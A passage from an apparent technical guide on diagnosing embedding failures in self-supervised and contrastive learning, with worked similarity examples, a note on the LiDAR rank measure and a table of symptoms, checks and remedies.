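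The similarity of related pairs can fall without harm if that of unrelated pairs falls further. For example, if the similarity of related pairs drops from 0.8 to 0.4 while that of unrelated pairs drops from 0.6 to 0, the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.4. But if related pairs drop from 0.8 to 0.2 and unrelated pairs only from 0.1 to 0, the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2, and the loss is probably separating samples that belong together. Another useful measure is how often a sample is closer to its related partner than to any of 100 unrelated samples.

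The table also refers to LiDAR, a measure of rank that Almpanakis and Kreshuk use alongside RankMe. LiDAR compares the variation between images with the variation between crops of the same image, so directions that vary only with the cropping add little to the measured rank.

| Symptom | Check | Remedies to try |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs get nearly the same embedding | Standard deviation of each dimension on varied held-out data | Negatives, a variance penalty or SIGReg; for agents, also a reward or action loss |
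| Embeddings use few dimensions | Effective rank or LiDAR on several thousand samples | Covariance penalty; larger batches with SIGReg |
| Related pairs become no closer than unrelated ones | Average cosine of both groups during training | Higher temperature; minimum time gap; removal of likely false negatives |
| Embeddings identify the episode but not the moment | Accuracy at picking the true next state from the same episode | Distant negatives from the same trajectory |
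| Embeddings record scenery but not the effects of actions | Accuracy at predicting the action from two frozen embeddings | Inverse-dynamics loss |
| A state's embedding changes with the rest of the batch | Embed the same state in several different batches | Normalisation that treats each sample separately |
| Accuracy falls sharply with small batches | Short training runs at two batch sizes | IConE, if the dataset is fixed |
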